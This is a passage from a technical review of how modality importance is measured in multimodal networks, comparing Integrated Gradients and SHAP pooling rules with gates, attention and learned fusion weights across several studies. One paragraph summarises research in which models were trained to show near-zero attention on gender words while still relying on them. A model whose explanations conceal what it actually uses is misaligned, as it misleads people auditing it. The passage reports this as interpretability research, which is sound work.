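*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), a Shapley-based measure for models of images and text, sums absolute values instead, because its aim is to show whether a word or patch is active, whichever way it pushes the prediction. The drawback is that noise no longer cancels. If 1,000 patches have scores of size 0.001 with random signs, their signed sum is typically about 0.03 in either direction, but their absolute values add up to 1. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that shares built from absolute values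 do not measure support for the prediction, and they keep the signed values for further analysis. Counting only positive scores ignores evidence against the prediction, so a modality that only lowered the risk would get a share of zero.

The mean and the L2 norm also depend on how finely the analyst divides the input. If each X-ray patch is split into four, each with a quarter of the original score, the signed sum and the sum of absolute values stay the same. The mean falls to a quarter of its value and the L2 norm to half, which reduces the X-ray's L2 share from 15% to 8% although the model has not changed.

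Researchers have tried to even out the number of features. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, which gives 16 patches in most of their examples. Saifullah and colleagues add up the signed scores within each word or image patch, then scale the sum down if the word or patch contains more numbers. A one-token word and a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels both contain 768 numbers, so both keep their full score, while a three-token word keeps a third. This makes single words and patches comparable, but a modality with more of them can still dominate when the scores are summed.

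To get modality shares, Saifullah and colleagues count how many of the top 10% of features belong to each modality. On a large set of scanned office documents, IG assigned most of the importance to the text, while occlusion and raw attention weights favoured the page image. All three used the same pooling rule, so the difference came from the methods. One likely reason is that IG often gave a word a large positive score for its text and a large negative score for its position on the page. On receipts and forms, both IG and occlusion assigned very little importance to the image.

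An analyst averaging scores over many patients must also decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. If potassium raises the predicted risk by 0.2 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, its score is 0.2 when absolute values are taken first and zero when they are taken after. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) averages signed scores first and acknowledges that they can cancel across participants. It also rescales the scores for brain images and for other variables separately, and notes that the two therefore can't be compared.

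### Sum or mean in a working system

The choice between a sum and a mean can change a model's accuracy when the model uses attributions to make its predictions. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar, 2026) describes such a model for MELD, a dataset of conversations. The task is to recognise one of seven emotions from the text, voice and face. The model uses seven tree-based classifiers, called experts: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three. The experts had between 512 features (face only) and 2,048 (all three).

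For each utterance, the researchers computed SHAP scores for every expert's features and pooled the absolute values into one number per expert, aₑ. They then converted these numbers into weights:

$$w_e = \frac{e^{a_e/\tau}}{\sum_{e'} e^{a_{e'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ, tuned on validation data, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest number. The system's prediction is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

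| Pooling of absolute SHAP scores | Weighted F1 on MELD | Average entropy of the weights | Utterances with one dominant expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5669 | 1.9454 | 0% |
| Median | 0.5682 | 1.9459 | 0% |
| Sum | 0.5957 | 0.3912 | 100% |

Weighted F1 measures classification performance, counting each class in proportion to its size. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, and seven equal weights have an entropy of 1.9459. The mean and the median therefore produced nearly a plain average of the experts, while the sum gave most of the weight to the three-modality expert for every utterance. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos with three sentiment classes, the sum again scored higher than the mean, 0.6519 against 0.6203.

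A hypothetical example with two experts shows how the weights can differ so much. One expert has 2,048 features with absolute scores that add up to 14, and the other has 768 features with absolute scores that add up to 10. With sums and the temperature of 1.5 that the researchers selected for them, the larger expert gets 94% of the weight. The means are about 0.007 and 0.013, so the smaller expert now ranks higher. But both means are tiny compared with the temperature of 0.7 selected for means, so each expert gets almost exactly 50% of the weight.

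The higher accuracy does not show that sums describe the experts more faithfully. A single classifier trained on all the features together scored 0.5955 on MELD, about the same as the sum-weighted system, which relied mainly on an expert of that kind. In another MELD comparison using sum-based weights, the three single-modality experts scored 0.5736. Adding the three-modality expert raised this to 0.6013, and using all seven experts did no better, at 0.5983. Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar conclude that the gain came mostly from including experts that combine modalities, and that their weights adapt little to individual utterances. A sum can also favour experts with many features, as they also note, and here the expert with the most features happened to be a good one.

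Dividing by the number of features penalises large modalities under IG just as it does under SHAP, because both methods are complete. The accuracy figures do not apply to IG, because the weights in this study are used to choose between separate classifiers, whereas IG shares describe the modalities within one network. IG would also not work on these classifiers, because the output of a decision tree changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

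### When features interact across modalities

Summing can also mislead when every score is positive and the modalities have only a few features. Take F = x·b₁·b₂, where x is the only feature of the image and b₁ and b₂ are two features of the text. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero. On IG's path all three features equal α, so the gradient for x is b₁b₂ = α² and

$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}$$

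By symmetry, b₁ and b₂ also score 1/3 each, so the signed sum gives the image 1/3 and the text 2/3. The modality Shapley value instead treats the text as a single unit. The output is 1 with both modalities and 0 with either one alone, so each modality gets ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1/2. Removing either modality reduces the output from 1 to 0, which fits the even split better.

The discrepancy grows with the number of text features. If the output is the product of the image feature and k text features, summed IG gives the image a share of 1/(k + 1), which is 10% with nine text features. The modality Shapley value remains 1/2. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains the corresponding difference for Shapley values. Feature-level values divide an interaction equally among the features involved, so a modality with more of these features receives more of the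 credit. IG divides the credit for a simple product in the same way.

A different pooling rule cannot solve this problem. The function G = (x + b₁ + b₂)/3 also gives each feature an IG score of 1/3 at the same input, but its modality Shapley values are 1/3 for the image and 2/3 for the text because its features do not interact. Since F and G have identical feature scores, any pooling rule must assign them the same shares and therefore disagree with the Shapley values for at least one of them. Using one feature per modality does not guarantee agreement either. For the function x·b² at (1, 1), IG still gives x a score of 1/3 and b 2/3, because the output rises more steeply with b.

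Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the Shapley values of a group's features sum to the group's own Shapley value if the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their version of the Shapley value is "true to the data" and lets correlated features share credit. With IG's fixed baseline, the first condition is enough, and each modality's summed score then equals the effect of returning it to its baseline. But researchers usually build multimodal networks to combine modalities in ways that a sum of separate functions cannot express.

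The alternative is to treat modalities as units from the start, which also leaves far fewer subsets to test. An analyst who also wants feature scores can use the Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes as a generalisation of the Shapley value for players in groups. The Owen value divides credit between groups first and then within them, so in the example x gets 1/2 and b₁ and b₂ get 1/4 each. However, features with identical roles in the function can receive different scores because they belong to different groups.

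Parcalabescu and Frank deliberately work in the other order. They distribute credit among all words and patches regardless of modality, then add it up within each modality, which would give 1/3 and 2/3 in the example. Hasić and colleagues don't divide the interaction. Their method reports separate numbers for the image, the text and the interaction, which would be 0, 0 and 1.

### The choice of layer

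Modality shares also depend on the layer at which the analyst computes the scores. Scores on the raw inputs cover the whole model, but an image may have 150,000 pixel values and a laboratory panel only 20 numbers. Scores at the fusion layer involve far fewer features, and the embeddings are often similar in size. However, these scores ignore how the encoders produce the embeddings, so they can credit a modality that has no effect. Suppose an X-ray encoder failed during training and produces the same embedding for every image. The classifier may still use that embedding as a constant. IG at the fusion layer with an all-zero baseline would then give the embedding a score, even though IG on the pixels would give zero. Using the encoder's output for a blank image as the baseline solves this particular problem, because the embedding then equals its baseline.

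The labels "image" and "text" are also reliable only until the modalities mix. Golovanevsky and colleagues apply IG to concatenated embeddings that each come from a single encoder, so every score belongs to one modality. After cross-attention, an embedding can carry information from both. In a toy example, a text signal t scales an image signal v, so the "image" embedding is v·t. If the classifier uses only this embedding, attribution at that layer gives the image 100%, whereas IG on v and t with a zero baseline gives each half. Parcalabescu and Frank assign no credit to the special tokens that transformers use to summarise a whole input, because these collect information from both modalities. They also mask image patches in the pixels rather than in the extracted features, since an image network may already have spread information from one region to its neighbours.

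In *MAEA*, Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) measured modality shares at the fusion layer for simulated household robots. The robots choose each action from a camera image, a written instruction and their previous action. The researchers used Input×Gradient, which gives one score for each number in an embedding, and pooled these scores with the L2 norm. They rejected the maximum because it ignores all but one number, and the sum of absolute values because many scores close to zero can add up. They also chose not to divide by the length of the embedding, because they wanted the shares to reflect the bias introduced when a designer gives one modality more numbers than another.

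These are reasonable arguments for using the L2 norm to summarise how the fusion layer behaves, but they do not make it a measure of reliance. The norm discards signs, does not preserve completeness, and is larger for modalities whose scores are concentrated in a few numbers. A total of 1 spread evenly over four numbers has an L2 norm of 0.5, but spread evenly over 100 numbers it has a norm of 0.1. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be sensitive to the pooling rule. They compare trained networks with untrained ones, but do not check the shares by removing a modality.

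*Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms* (Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same combination of Input×Gradient and L2 pooling, and also trains a model towards chosen shares by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as the shares move away from a target. On a dataset of video clips with sound, a standard model's shares were 74% audio and 26% video. With the penalty, the shares were 50% each, but accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.01%.

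The model may have learned to use the video more without benefiting from it. Or its scores may have changed without any change in its reliance on the video. For example, if two numbers in the video embedding are always equal and the classifier multiplies one by 5 and the other by −5, their effects on the output cancel. When both numbers are 1, their Input×Gradient scores are 5 and −5, which sum to zero but have an L2 norm of about 7.1. The penalty would reward a network for adding such pairs. Yerramilli and colleagues report only accuracy, a related performance measure and the shares, so these results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

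## What gates, attention and other fusion weights measure

A learned modality weight avoids most of these choices because obtaining it requires no baseline, path or pooling rule. In many models, it also multiplies a signal that the prediction depends on. But the weights are a sensible standard for judging IG shares only if they measure reliance better than IG does.

### A weight has no scale of its own

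Suppose a model computes a risk score by adding up two weighted branch outputs, one from the notes and one from the X-ray:

$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

The weights are 0.7 for the notes and 0.3 for the X-ray. For one patient, the notes branch outputs 1 and the X-ray branch outputs 5, so the notes contribute 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the score and the X-ray contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The X-ray has the smaller weight but accounts for 68% of the score. IG on the branch outputs with a zero baseline also gives 0.7 and 1.5, because it multiplies each output by the score's gradient with respect to that output, which here is the weight.

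The weights can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. If an engineer halves the X-ray's weight to 0.15 and doubles the parameters in the last layer of its branch, the branch outputs 10 instead of 5. The X-ray still contributes 1.5, and no prediction or IG score changes. Statisticians call such a weight unidentifiable because the model's behaviour does not determine its value.

Forcing the weights to add up to 1 does not solve the problem. A second network with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and branch outputs of 1.4 and 3 produces the same two contributions as the original, and so does a third with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and outputs of 7 and about 1.67. All three networks make the same predictions, but the weights rank the branches in the opposite order to IG in the original, tie in the second and match IG's ranking in the third.

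Gates that compute a new weight for each patient have the same weakness, because a constant factor can still be moved from the gate into the branch. Comparisons between patients are more robust. If the gate for the notes is 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, it is still twice as large for the first patient after this rescaling. But the branch output also differs between patients, and a small output can offset a large gate.

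The best argument for treating fusion weights as evidence of what a model relies on is that training tends to favour some networks over others that compute the same function. Many training methods penalise the sum of squared parameters. If a weight w multiplies a single branch parameter v and the task fixes their product at p, the penalty w² + v² is smallest when both equal √p. A modality with four times the effect of another then gets twice the weight, so the weights rank the modalities correctly but understate the ratio between them. However, real branches have many layers and inputs of different sizes, and training is not guaranteed to reach this balance.

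### Normalisation in InTense

A designer can also remove the ambiguity deliberately. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, present InTense, a fusion method that aims to make the weights themselves interpretable. In its basic version, each modality has its own sub-network and a single linear layer adds up the results. The researchers prove that the modality weights can come from the parameters of that layer after training. In the simplest case, the weight of modality m is

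$$\beta_m = \frac{\lVert w_m \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert}$$

where w_m is the vector of fusion parameters for that modality and ‖w_m‖ is its length.

This formula still depends on the scale of the sub-networks' outputs. In preliminary experiments, Varshneya and colleagues found that the scores could mislead when some modalities had large activations. They therefore normalise each modality's embedding f_m before fusion:

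$$\tilde f_m(x) = \frac{f_m(x) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here μ_m is the average embedding in a batch of training examples, and σ_m² is the average squared distance from it. Doubling a sub-network's output also doubles μ_m and σ_m, so the normalised embedding stays the same and the fusion weight doesn't need to change. If the two branch outputs in the earlier example were typically 1 and 5 away from their averages, the same model would now need weights of 0.7 and 1.5, and the X-ray would have the larger weight. Standard batch normalisation then applies a learned rescaling to each feature. This would bring the ambiguity back, and InTense leaves it out.

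Subtracting the average also changes what the weight measures. If a sub-network produces the same embedding for every patient, the subtraction reduces it to zeros, so the sub-network can't receive credit for a constant output. The weight then describes how much a modality moves the prediction away from its average, much as IG does with an average baseline.

The full version of InTense also gives weights to interactions, which it represents by multiplying the embeddings of different modalities. This creates a second problem. If one number in each embedding is always 1, the product also contains every other number in the embeddings unchanged. The network can then put the separate effects of two modalities inside the product, which reduces the penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty for separate effects of size 3 and 4 is 3 + 4 = 7, but it is only √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they are parts of one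 product. The weights would then indicate an interaction that does not exist. Centring each embedding before the multiplication removes the constant. With three or more modalities, two of them can still multiply to a constant, for example if both are 1 or both are −1 in every input, so the researchers derive a more elaborate correction for larger groups.

They tested InTense on artificial sequences of letters. In one test, three of ten modalities contained an informative pattern, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights increased with these probabilities and were very low for the other seven modalities. In another test, the label was the "exclusive or" of two modalities, and a third was irrelevant. InTense gave a high weight only to the interaction of the first two, whereas an earlier method concentrated its weights on higher-order interactions, especially the one among all three.

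These results show that fusion weights can be informative in a network designed to make them so. But if two modalities carry the same signal, the network can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions on real data, and the penalty determines the split. The formula also requires the weighted sum to go straight to the output. In most gated networks, the sum passes through further layers, which may amplify one modality and discard another.

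### Similar average weights, different gates

The best evidence on what ordinary gates do comes from *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026), in which Shu, Xie and colleagues trained networks to outline clinically significant prostate cancer using three types of MRI image: T2-weighted images, which show anatomy, and HBV and ADC images, which are based on the diffusion of water. They had 1,500 examinations, of which 404 showed such cancer.

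Each of the three image types passes through its own encoder. A small estimator scores each encoder's output, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network combines the outputs in these proportions. A second gate then rescales individual features, and the result goes to a larger network, the backbone. The researchers used two backbones: nnU-Net, a convolutional network that is standard in medical imaging, and Mamba, which processes the image as a sequence. They analysed 15 trained models for each backbone, from five splits of the data and three random starting points. During training, they randomly removed one image type from some examples (modality dropout).

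Designers often justify gates by assuming that they adapt to each case, for example by giving less weight to a blurred scan. Shu and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the weights varied between patients, and by checking whether performance fell when they replaced each patient's gate output with the training-set average.

| Average over 15 models | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weights for T2-weighted, HBV and ADC | 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
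| Standard deviation of the weights between patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Loss in detection score after replacement | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Loss in Dice (overlap with the true outline) after replacement | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| Models whose detection score changed by less than 0.01 | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The gate's average weights are similar on nnU-Net and Mamba, but the weights vary about 11 times as much between patients on Mamba. Even the least variable Mamba model had a higher standard deviation (0.0243) than the most variable nnU-Net model (0.0047). On nnU-Net, the gate gave nearly the same weights to every patient, and replacing its output with the average made almost no difference. On Mamba, the same replacement reduced Dice in all 15 models.

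Comparing IG shares with the average weights would therefore apply nearly the same standard to two groups of models whose gates behave very differently. The constant weights on nnU-Net don't show how much the network relies on each image type either. If a weight hardly varies, replacing it with its average has no effect, whether the image it multiplies is essential or useless. The T2-weighted image has about twice the weight of either diffusion image, although Shu and colleagues describe the diffusion images as carrying the main signal for significant cancer. The networks may rely most on the T2-weighted image, or the diffusion streams may contain larger numbers or matter more to later layers.

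The results of Shu and colleagues support the claim that the gate weights on Mamba carry useful information about the individual case. Shu and colleagues go further and conclude that the gates direct attention to the better images for each patient, but they did not compare the weights with scan quality. They suggest that a gate is redundant in a convolutional network, which already learns to weight its input channels, while Mamba has no such mechanism. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because they tested only two backbones.

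The gates' effect on accuracy is also less clear than the replacement test suggests. Adding the gate and modality dropout lowered nnU-Net's detection score from 0.736 to 0.700 but raised Mamba's from 0.649 to 0.672. Mamba scored 0.671 with modality dropout and no gate, so dropout may account for nearly all of its gain. However, the researchers trained only five models of that kind. A network can depend on its gate even if the gate doesn't improve accuracy, because the later layers learn to work with whatever weights the gate supplies.

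### Streams that already mix the modalities

A weight also needs a clear label. In the prostate networks each stream holds one image type when it reaches the first gate, but many other models exchange information between modalities earlier. Wang and Shang (2026), in *PQFA*, trained such a model to assign films to 23 genres from a poster and a plot summary, using a public dataset called MM-IMDb. The text and the image first pass through layers of cross-attention in both directions. The model then combines the two resulting streams:

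$$z = g \odot z_T + (1 - g) \odot z_I$$

The streams z_T and z_I are vectors of 128 numbers. The gate g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 128 positions, and ⊙ multiplies vectors position by position. A gate value above 0.5 favours the text stream. The study's main purpose was to add a branch of small simulated quantum circuits after this step, but the researchers also tested the model without that branch.

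On the test set, the gate values were centred below 0.5, and most films' average gate value was also below 0.5, so the model gave somewhat more weight to the image stream. Removing inputs from the trained model gives the opposite ranking, with text above images. Wang and Shang replaced some plot summaries with empty text, or some posters with blank images, and measured micro-F1, a classification score with a maximum of 100.

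| Micro-F1 on MM-IMDb | Complete inputs | 90% of images missing | 90% of texts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model without the added branch | 67.57 | 63.35 | 27.78 |
| Full model | 68.28 | 64.19 | 36.96 |

In the model without the added branch, removing the texts lowered the score by about 40 points, and removing the images lowered it by about 4. If IG assigned most of the attribution to the text, it would match the removal test but not the gate.

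Wang and Shang warn against reading the gate values as the causal importance of text and images, because the gate does not weigh raw text against raw images. Cross-attention has already put information from the plot summary into the image stream, so a large weight on that stream can pass on a great deal of text information. As a toy example, let the text stream be t and the image stream v + 2t, where v is the information from the poster. With a gate of 0.4, the fused signal is 0.4t + 0.6(v + 2t) = 1.6t + 0.6v. The image stream gets the larger gate weight, but the coefficient on t is more than twice the coefficient on v.

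They do not test this explanation directly, for instance by measuring how much the image stream changes when the text is missing. Averaging may also contribute to the mismatch. Many of the 128 gate values give more weight to the image stream, but a substantial minority give more weight to the text. A plain average counts them all equally, even if some have no effect on the classifier's output.

The removal test also has a weakness, because part of the gated model's 40-point loss probably comes from unfamiliar input. With 90% of the texts missing and all the posters present, the gated model scored 27.78, while a separate model trained only on posters scored 32.63, so the gated model must have handled empty text badly. Even so, the gate still fails as a measure of importance, because a model trained only on the text scored 63.88, nearly as much as the gated model with both inputs.

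### Learned weights against equal weights

If the weights capture information the model relies on, replacing them with equal weights should reduce its accuracy. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, tried this with models that detect humour or sarcasm from text, audio and video. Their method, IAF, leaves the most informative modality unchanged and lets the weaker ones attend to the others. Each modality then has its own classifier, and a gate combines the classifiers' outputs using three weights that add up to 1. No layers follow this step, so the weights are closer to the prediction than in most gated models.

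They compared this learned gate with equal weights and with fixed weights based on a ranking of the modalities. The MultiHuSE dataset covers humour styles, UR-FUNNY covers humour in talks, and MUStARD covers sarcasm in television comedies. BERT, E5 and GloVe encode the text.

| Accuracy (%) | Learned gate | Fixed ranking | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHuSE, BERT | 74.74 | 74.99 | 74.86 |
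| MultiHuSE, E5 | 78.06 | 78.52 | 78.02 |
| UR-FUNNY, GloVe | 70.72 | 70.32 | 69.42 |
| MUStARD, BERT | 82.61 | 81.74 | 81.88 |
| MUStARD, E5 | 83.33 | 82.03 | 81.88 |

The learned gate did no better than equal weights on MultiHuSE. It did better on the other two datasets, by up to 1.45 points, but its advantage on MUStARD is uncertain because accuracy there varied by about 4 points between splits of the data. The gate's weight on text still ranged from 0.02 to 0.97 across example utterances from MultiHuSE, so large variation in the weights doesn't prove that a gate improves a model.

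The average weights also correspond poorly to how accurate each modality is on its own. In one MultiHuSE setup with BERT, the average weights were 0.355 for text, 0.206 for audio and 0.439 for video, although a model using only text reached 70.2% accuracy and one using only video reached 45.6%. Kenneth and colleagues write that the modality they leave unchanged, which is text on this dataset, consistently has the highest average weight, but this setup is an exception. It uses encoders that the researchers had trained to imitate stronger models. That training raised the accuracy of video alone by only about 2 points, but it raised video's average weight from 0.171 to 0.439.

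Mixing is again a likely reason, because the video classifier receives features that have attended to the text and the audio. On its own, this classifier reached 65.6%, about 20 points more than video alone. The weight of 0.439 applies to this combined signal. In the E5 setup, the video pathway had about twice the weight of the audio pathway, 0.391 against 0.197, yet versions of the model without video and without audio each lost about 1.5 points of accuracy. A version without text lost 12 points. These versions appear to have been trained separately, so the accuracy losses reflect the information in each modality more than one fixed model's reliance on it.

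Some gates adjust appropriately when an input is missing. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*, Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026) built a sentiment model that feeds audio and video into a language model through gates. When they removed the video from a Chinese test set, the video gates closed and the audio gates opened, mostly in the earlier layers. They had not explicitly trained the gates to do this. That the video gates closed is evidence that they react to whether a usable signal is present.

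It is harder to explain why the audio gates opened. As Filippakopoulos and colleagues describe the design, these gates depend only on the text and the audio, and masks keep video information from reaching them, so removing the video should not change them. The gates also have little effect on accuracy. Removing the ones that control the incoming audio and video lowered accuracy from 84.30% to 83.98% on the Chinese dataset and from 87.79% to 87.50% on an English one. A gate can therefore move in the right direction even if its value is a poor measure of how much the prediction depends on a modality.

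### Two sets of weights in one model

If a model has more than one kind of learned weight, the weights may also conflict with each other. In *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation*, Chen and Huang (2026) studied 186 people, a third with major depression, a third with milder symptoms and a third with neither. Their models used eye tracking, facial behaviour and speech transcripts to classify each person and estimate symptom severity.

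The more advanced model has both a gate and a Transformer, which combines the modalities through attention. Facial behaviour had the largest gate weight, followed by eye tracking and then language. But language had a relatively larger role in the attention weights than in the gate weights. Chen and Huang suggest that language contributes by interacting with the other modalities. This may be correct, but an analyst still has two sets of learned weights to test IG against, and an IG share for language could match one and contradict the other.

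Besides the embeddings, the gate receives information on whether each modality is available and how much of its data is missing. Among people with the most missing data, the weights shifted towards the more complete modalities. This is sensible, but it means that a low average weight may reflect frequent gaps in the data as well as a lack of useful information. A simple linear classifier also performed well with the facial features alone, which suggests that they are informative. This gives some independent support for the high weight on facial behaviour, but it does not show how much this model relies on it.

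### The dispute over attention

Language-model researchers debated what attention weights mean well before most of these gate studies. An attention weight sets how much of each word's representation goes into a blend, so it can be read as an explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks for tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out individual words. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of attention weights that produced almost the same prediction.

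Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero one after another, starting with the largest, until the model changed its decision. When they removed weights in an order based on gradients instead, the decision often changed after fewer removals, so the largest attention weights were not reliably the most important ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Constructing different weights for one sentence therefore does not show that training could have produced a model that uses such weights throughout. They proposed stricter tests, including comparing the model with one that has equal attention weights. On some datasets equal weights did about as well, which leaves little for attention to explain. On others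 the learned weights were useful, and they even helped a simpler network that received them as fixed numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be the only possible one or merely a plausible one.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) later showed that the scale problem occurs in real language models. BERT often puts large attention weights on punctuation and on the markers that separate sentences, but the vectors it multiplies by those weights are small, so they contribute little. The researchers recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This is the same correction as multiplying 0.3 by 5 in the example of the notes and the X-ray.

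Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, answered part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. They penalized models during training for attending to particular words, such as words that reveal a person's gender when the task is to predict their occupation. The models learned to give these words very little attention while still using them. Training can therefore produce a whole model with misleading attention weights, at least when someone intends it to.

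Attention weights can still be useful. On Saifullah and colleagues' scanned office documents, raw attention weights identified the same dominant modality as occlusion, which measures reliance directly, but IG did not.

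## Integrated Gradients compared with learned weights on hospital records

Unlike gates and attention weights, the weights in the most direct comparison with IG do not act inside the network that makes the prediction. Golovanevsky and colleagues learned one weight per modality during pre-training and compared these weights with IG shares from a classifier trained afterwards. They used patients from MIMIC, a large database of de-identified hospital records, who had data in all five modalities: discharge summaries, radiology reports, chest X-rays, demographics, and time series of vital signs and laboratory results. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. The other, phenotyping, was to predict which of 25 conditions the patient had.

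### A weight on each term of the loss

The pre-training was contrastive, which means that it trained the encoders to give similar embeddings to data from the same patient and dissimilar embeddings to data from different patients. It used no information about deaths or diagnoses. With three or more modalities, the researchers used a One-Versus-Others loss, which compares each modality with the average of the rest. For modality i and a batch of N patients, the loss is

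$$\ell_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(x_k^i,\ \bar x_k^{-i})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(x_k^i,\ \bar x_m^{-i})/\tau\bigr)}$$

where x_k^i is patient k's embedding for modality i, and x̄_k^{-i} is the average of the same patient's other embeddings. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a trained constant. The loss is low if an X-ray embedding, for example, is much closer to the other data of its own patient than to those of anyone else in the batch. With 64 patients, an embedding that gives no clue to the patient's identity has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2 per patient, and a perfect match has a loss near zero.

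The total loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i\,\ell_i$$

The λ's are the learned modality weights. Training adjusts them together with the encoders, and a softmax keeps their sum at 1.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then built two kinds of model from the results. For the contrastive classifier, they froze the encoders, concatenated the five embeddings and trained a small network on top for each task. The other model, the Modality-Gated LSTM, keeps only the five weights and trains its encoders from scratch. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it updates one input at a time, and here each modality is one input:

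$$C_t = F_t \odot C_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,(I_t \odot \tilde C_t)$$

C_t is the memory after modality t, F_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, and I_t ⊙ C̃_t is the new information. A weight of 0.1 therefore scales a modality's new information to a tenth of its full strength in the memory, although later layers can amplify it.

The researchers computed IG for the contrastive classifier, using the concatenated embeddings as its input. The λ's appear in the gated LSTM, not in that classifier, and the researchers report no IG scores for the LSTM.

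### The published weights and shares

| Modality | Learned weight λ | IG share, mortality | IG share, phenotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.336 |
| Radiology reports | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Demographics | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.207 |
| Time series | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the attributions align overall with the weights. They don't report a measure of agreement, so the correlations and counts below come from a new analysis of their published figures.

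Kendall's rank correlation counts the pairs of modalities that the two lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. For mortality, the lists agree on all ten pairs, so the correlation is 1.0. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, is about 0.90. For phenotyping, radiology reports fall from second place to fourth, behind demographics and X-rays, so the lists disagree on two of the ten pairs and the Kendall correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The Pearson correlation is about 0.68.

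These high correlations are weak evidence of a connection, because with only five modalities a fairly good match is easy to get by chance. Of the 120 possible orderings of five modalities, one agrees perfectly with the weights, four disagree on one pair and nine disagree on two pairs. A random ordering would therefore match the weights at least as well as the phenotyping shares do in 14 cases out of 120, or about 12% of the time.

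The mortality result is stronger, since a random ordering would match perfectly less than 1% of the time. However, the top three IG shares are close together, at 0.264, 0.249 and 0.237, and the researchers give no spread for them. If another training run could easily reorder these three, the match is secure only in placing X-rays fourth and time series last, which 6 of the 120 possible orderings (5%) would also do. The two tasks are also not independent tests, because both use the same weights and the same pre-training method.

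Much of the agreement between IG and the learned weights comes from the time series, which have the lowest value in every column. Without them, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.84 for mortality and from 0.68 to 0.39 for phenotyping. The Kendall correlation for phenotyping falls to 0.33. The largest disagreement is over radiology reports, whose IG share for phenotyping is half their learned weight. No fixed set of weights could match both tasks exactly, because the IG ranking of the modalities differs between them.

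The researchers also don't say whether they took absolute values of the IG scores before summing or averaging them, or how they combined the 25 phenotyping outputs. The choice between summing and averaging doesn't affect the shares, because all five embeddings have the same length.

### Why an easily matched modality gets a larger weight

Golovanevsky and colleagues describe the weights as favouring more informative modalities. What the weights actually favour follows from the loss. Suppose that each weight comes from an underlying score a through a softmax, so that λ_i = exp(a_i)/Σ_j exp(a_j). The derivative of the total loss with respect to one score is then

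$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \lambda_i\,(\ell_i - L)$$

Because the weights add up to 1, L is the weighted average of the individual losses. Gradient descent reduces L by raising the score of any modality whose loss is below L and lowering the score of any modality whose loss is above it. For example, with two modalities, equal weights and losses of 1 and 3, L is 2 and its derivatives with respect to the scores are −0.5 and +0.5. If both scores start at 0, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes them to 0.05 and −0.05, and changes the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.525 and 0.475.

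If the losses stayed the same, the weights would keep shifting until the easiest modality had almost all the weight, because that reduces the total loss the most. The published weights are far from this extreme, so they probably depend partly on the learning rate and on when training stopped.

The researchers' own description is slightly different. They update the weights directly and apply the softmax to them after each step. This pulls the weights towards equality, but the order is the same. If the weights settle at constant values under a learning rate η, they satisfy

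$$\ln\lambda_i - \lambda_i = c - \eta\,\ell_i$$

where c is the same for every modality. The left side increases with λ_i between 0 and 1, so a lower loss still means a higher weight.

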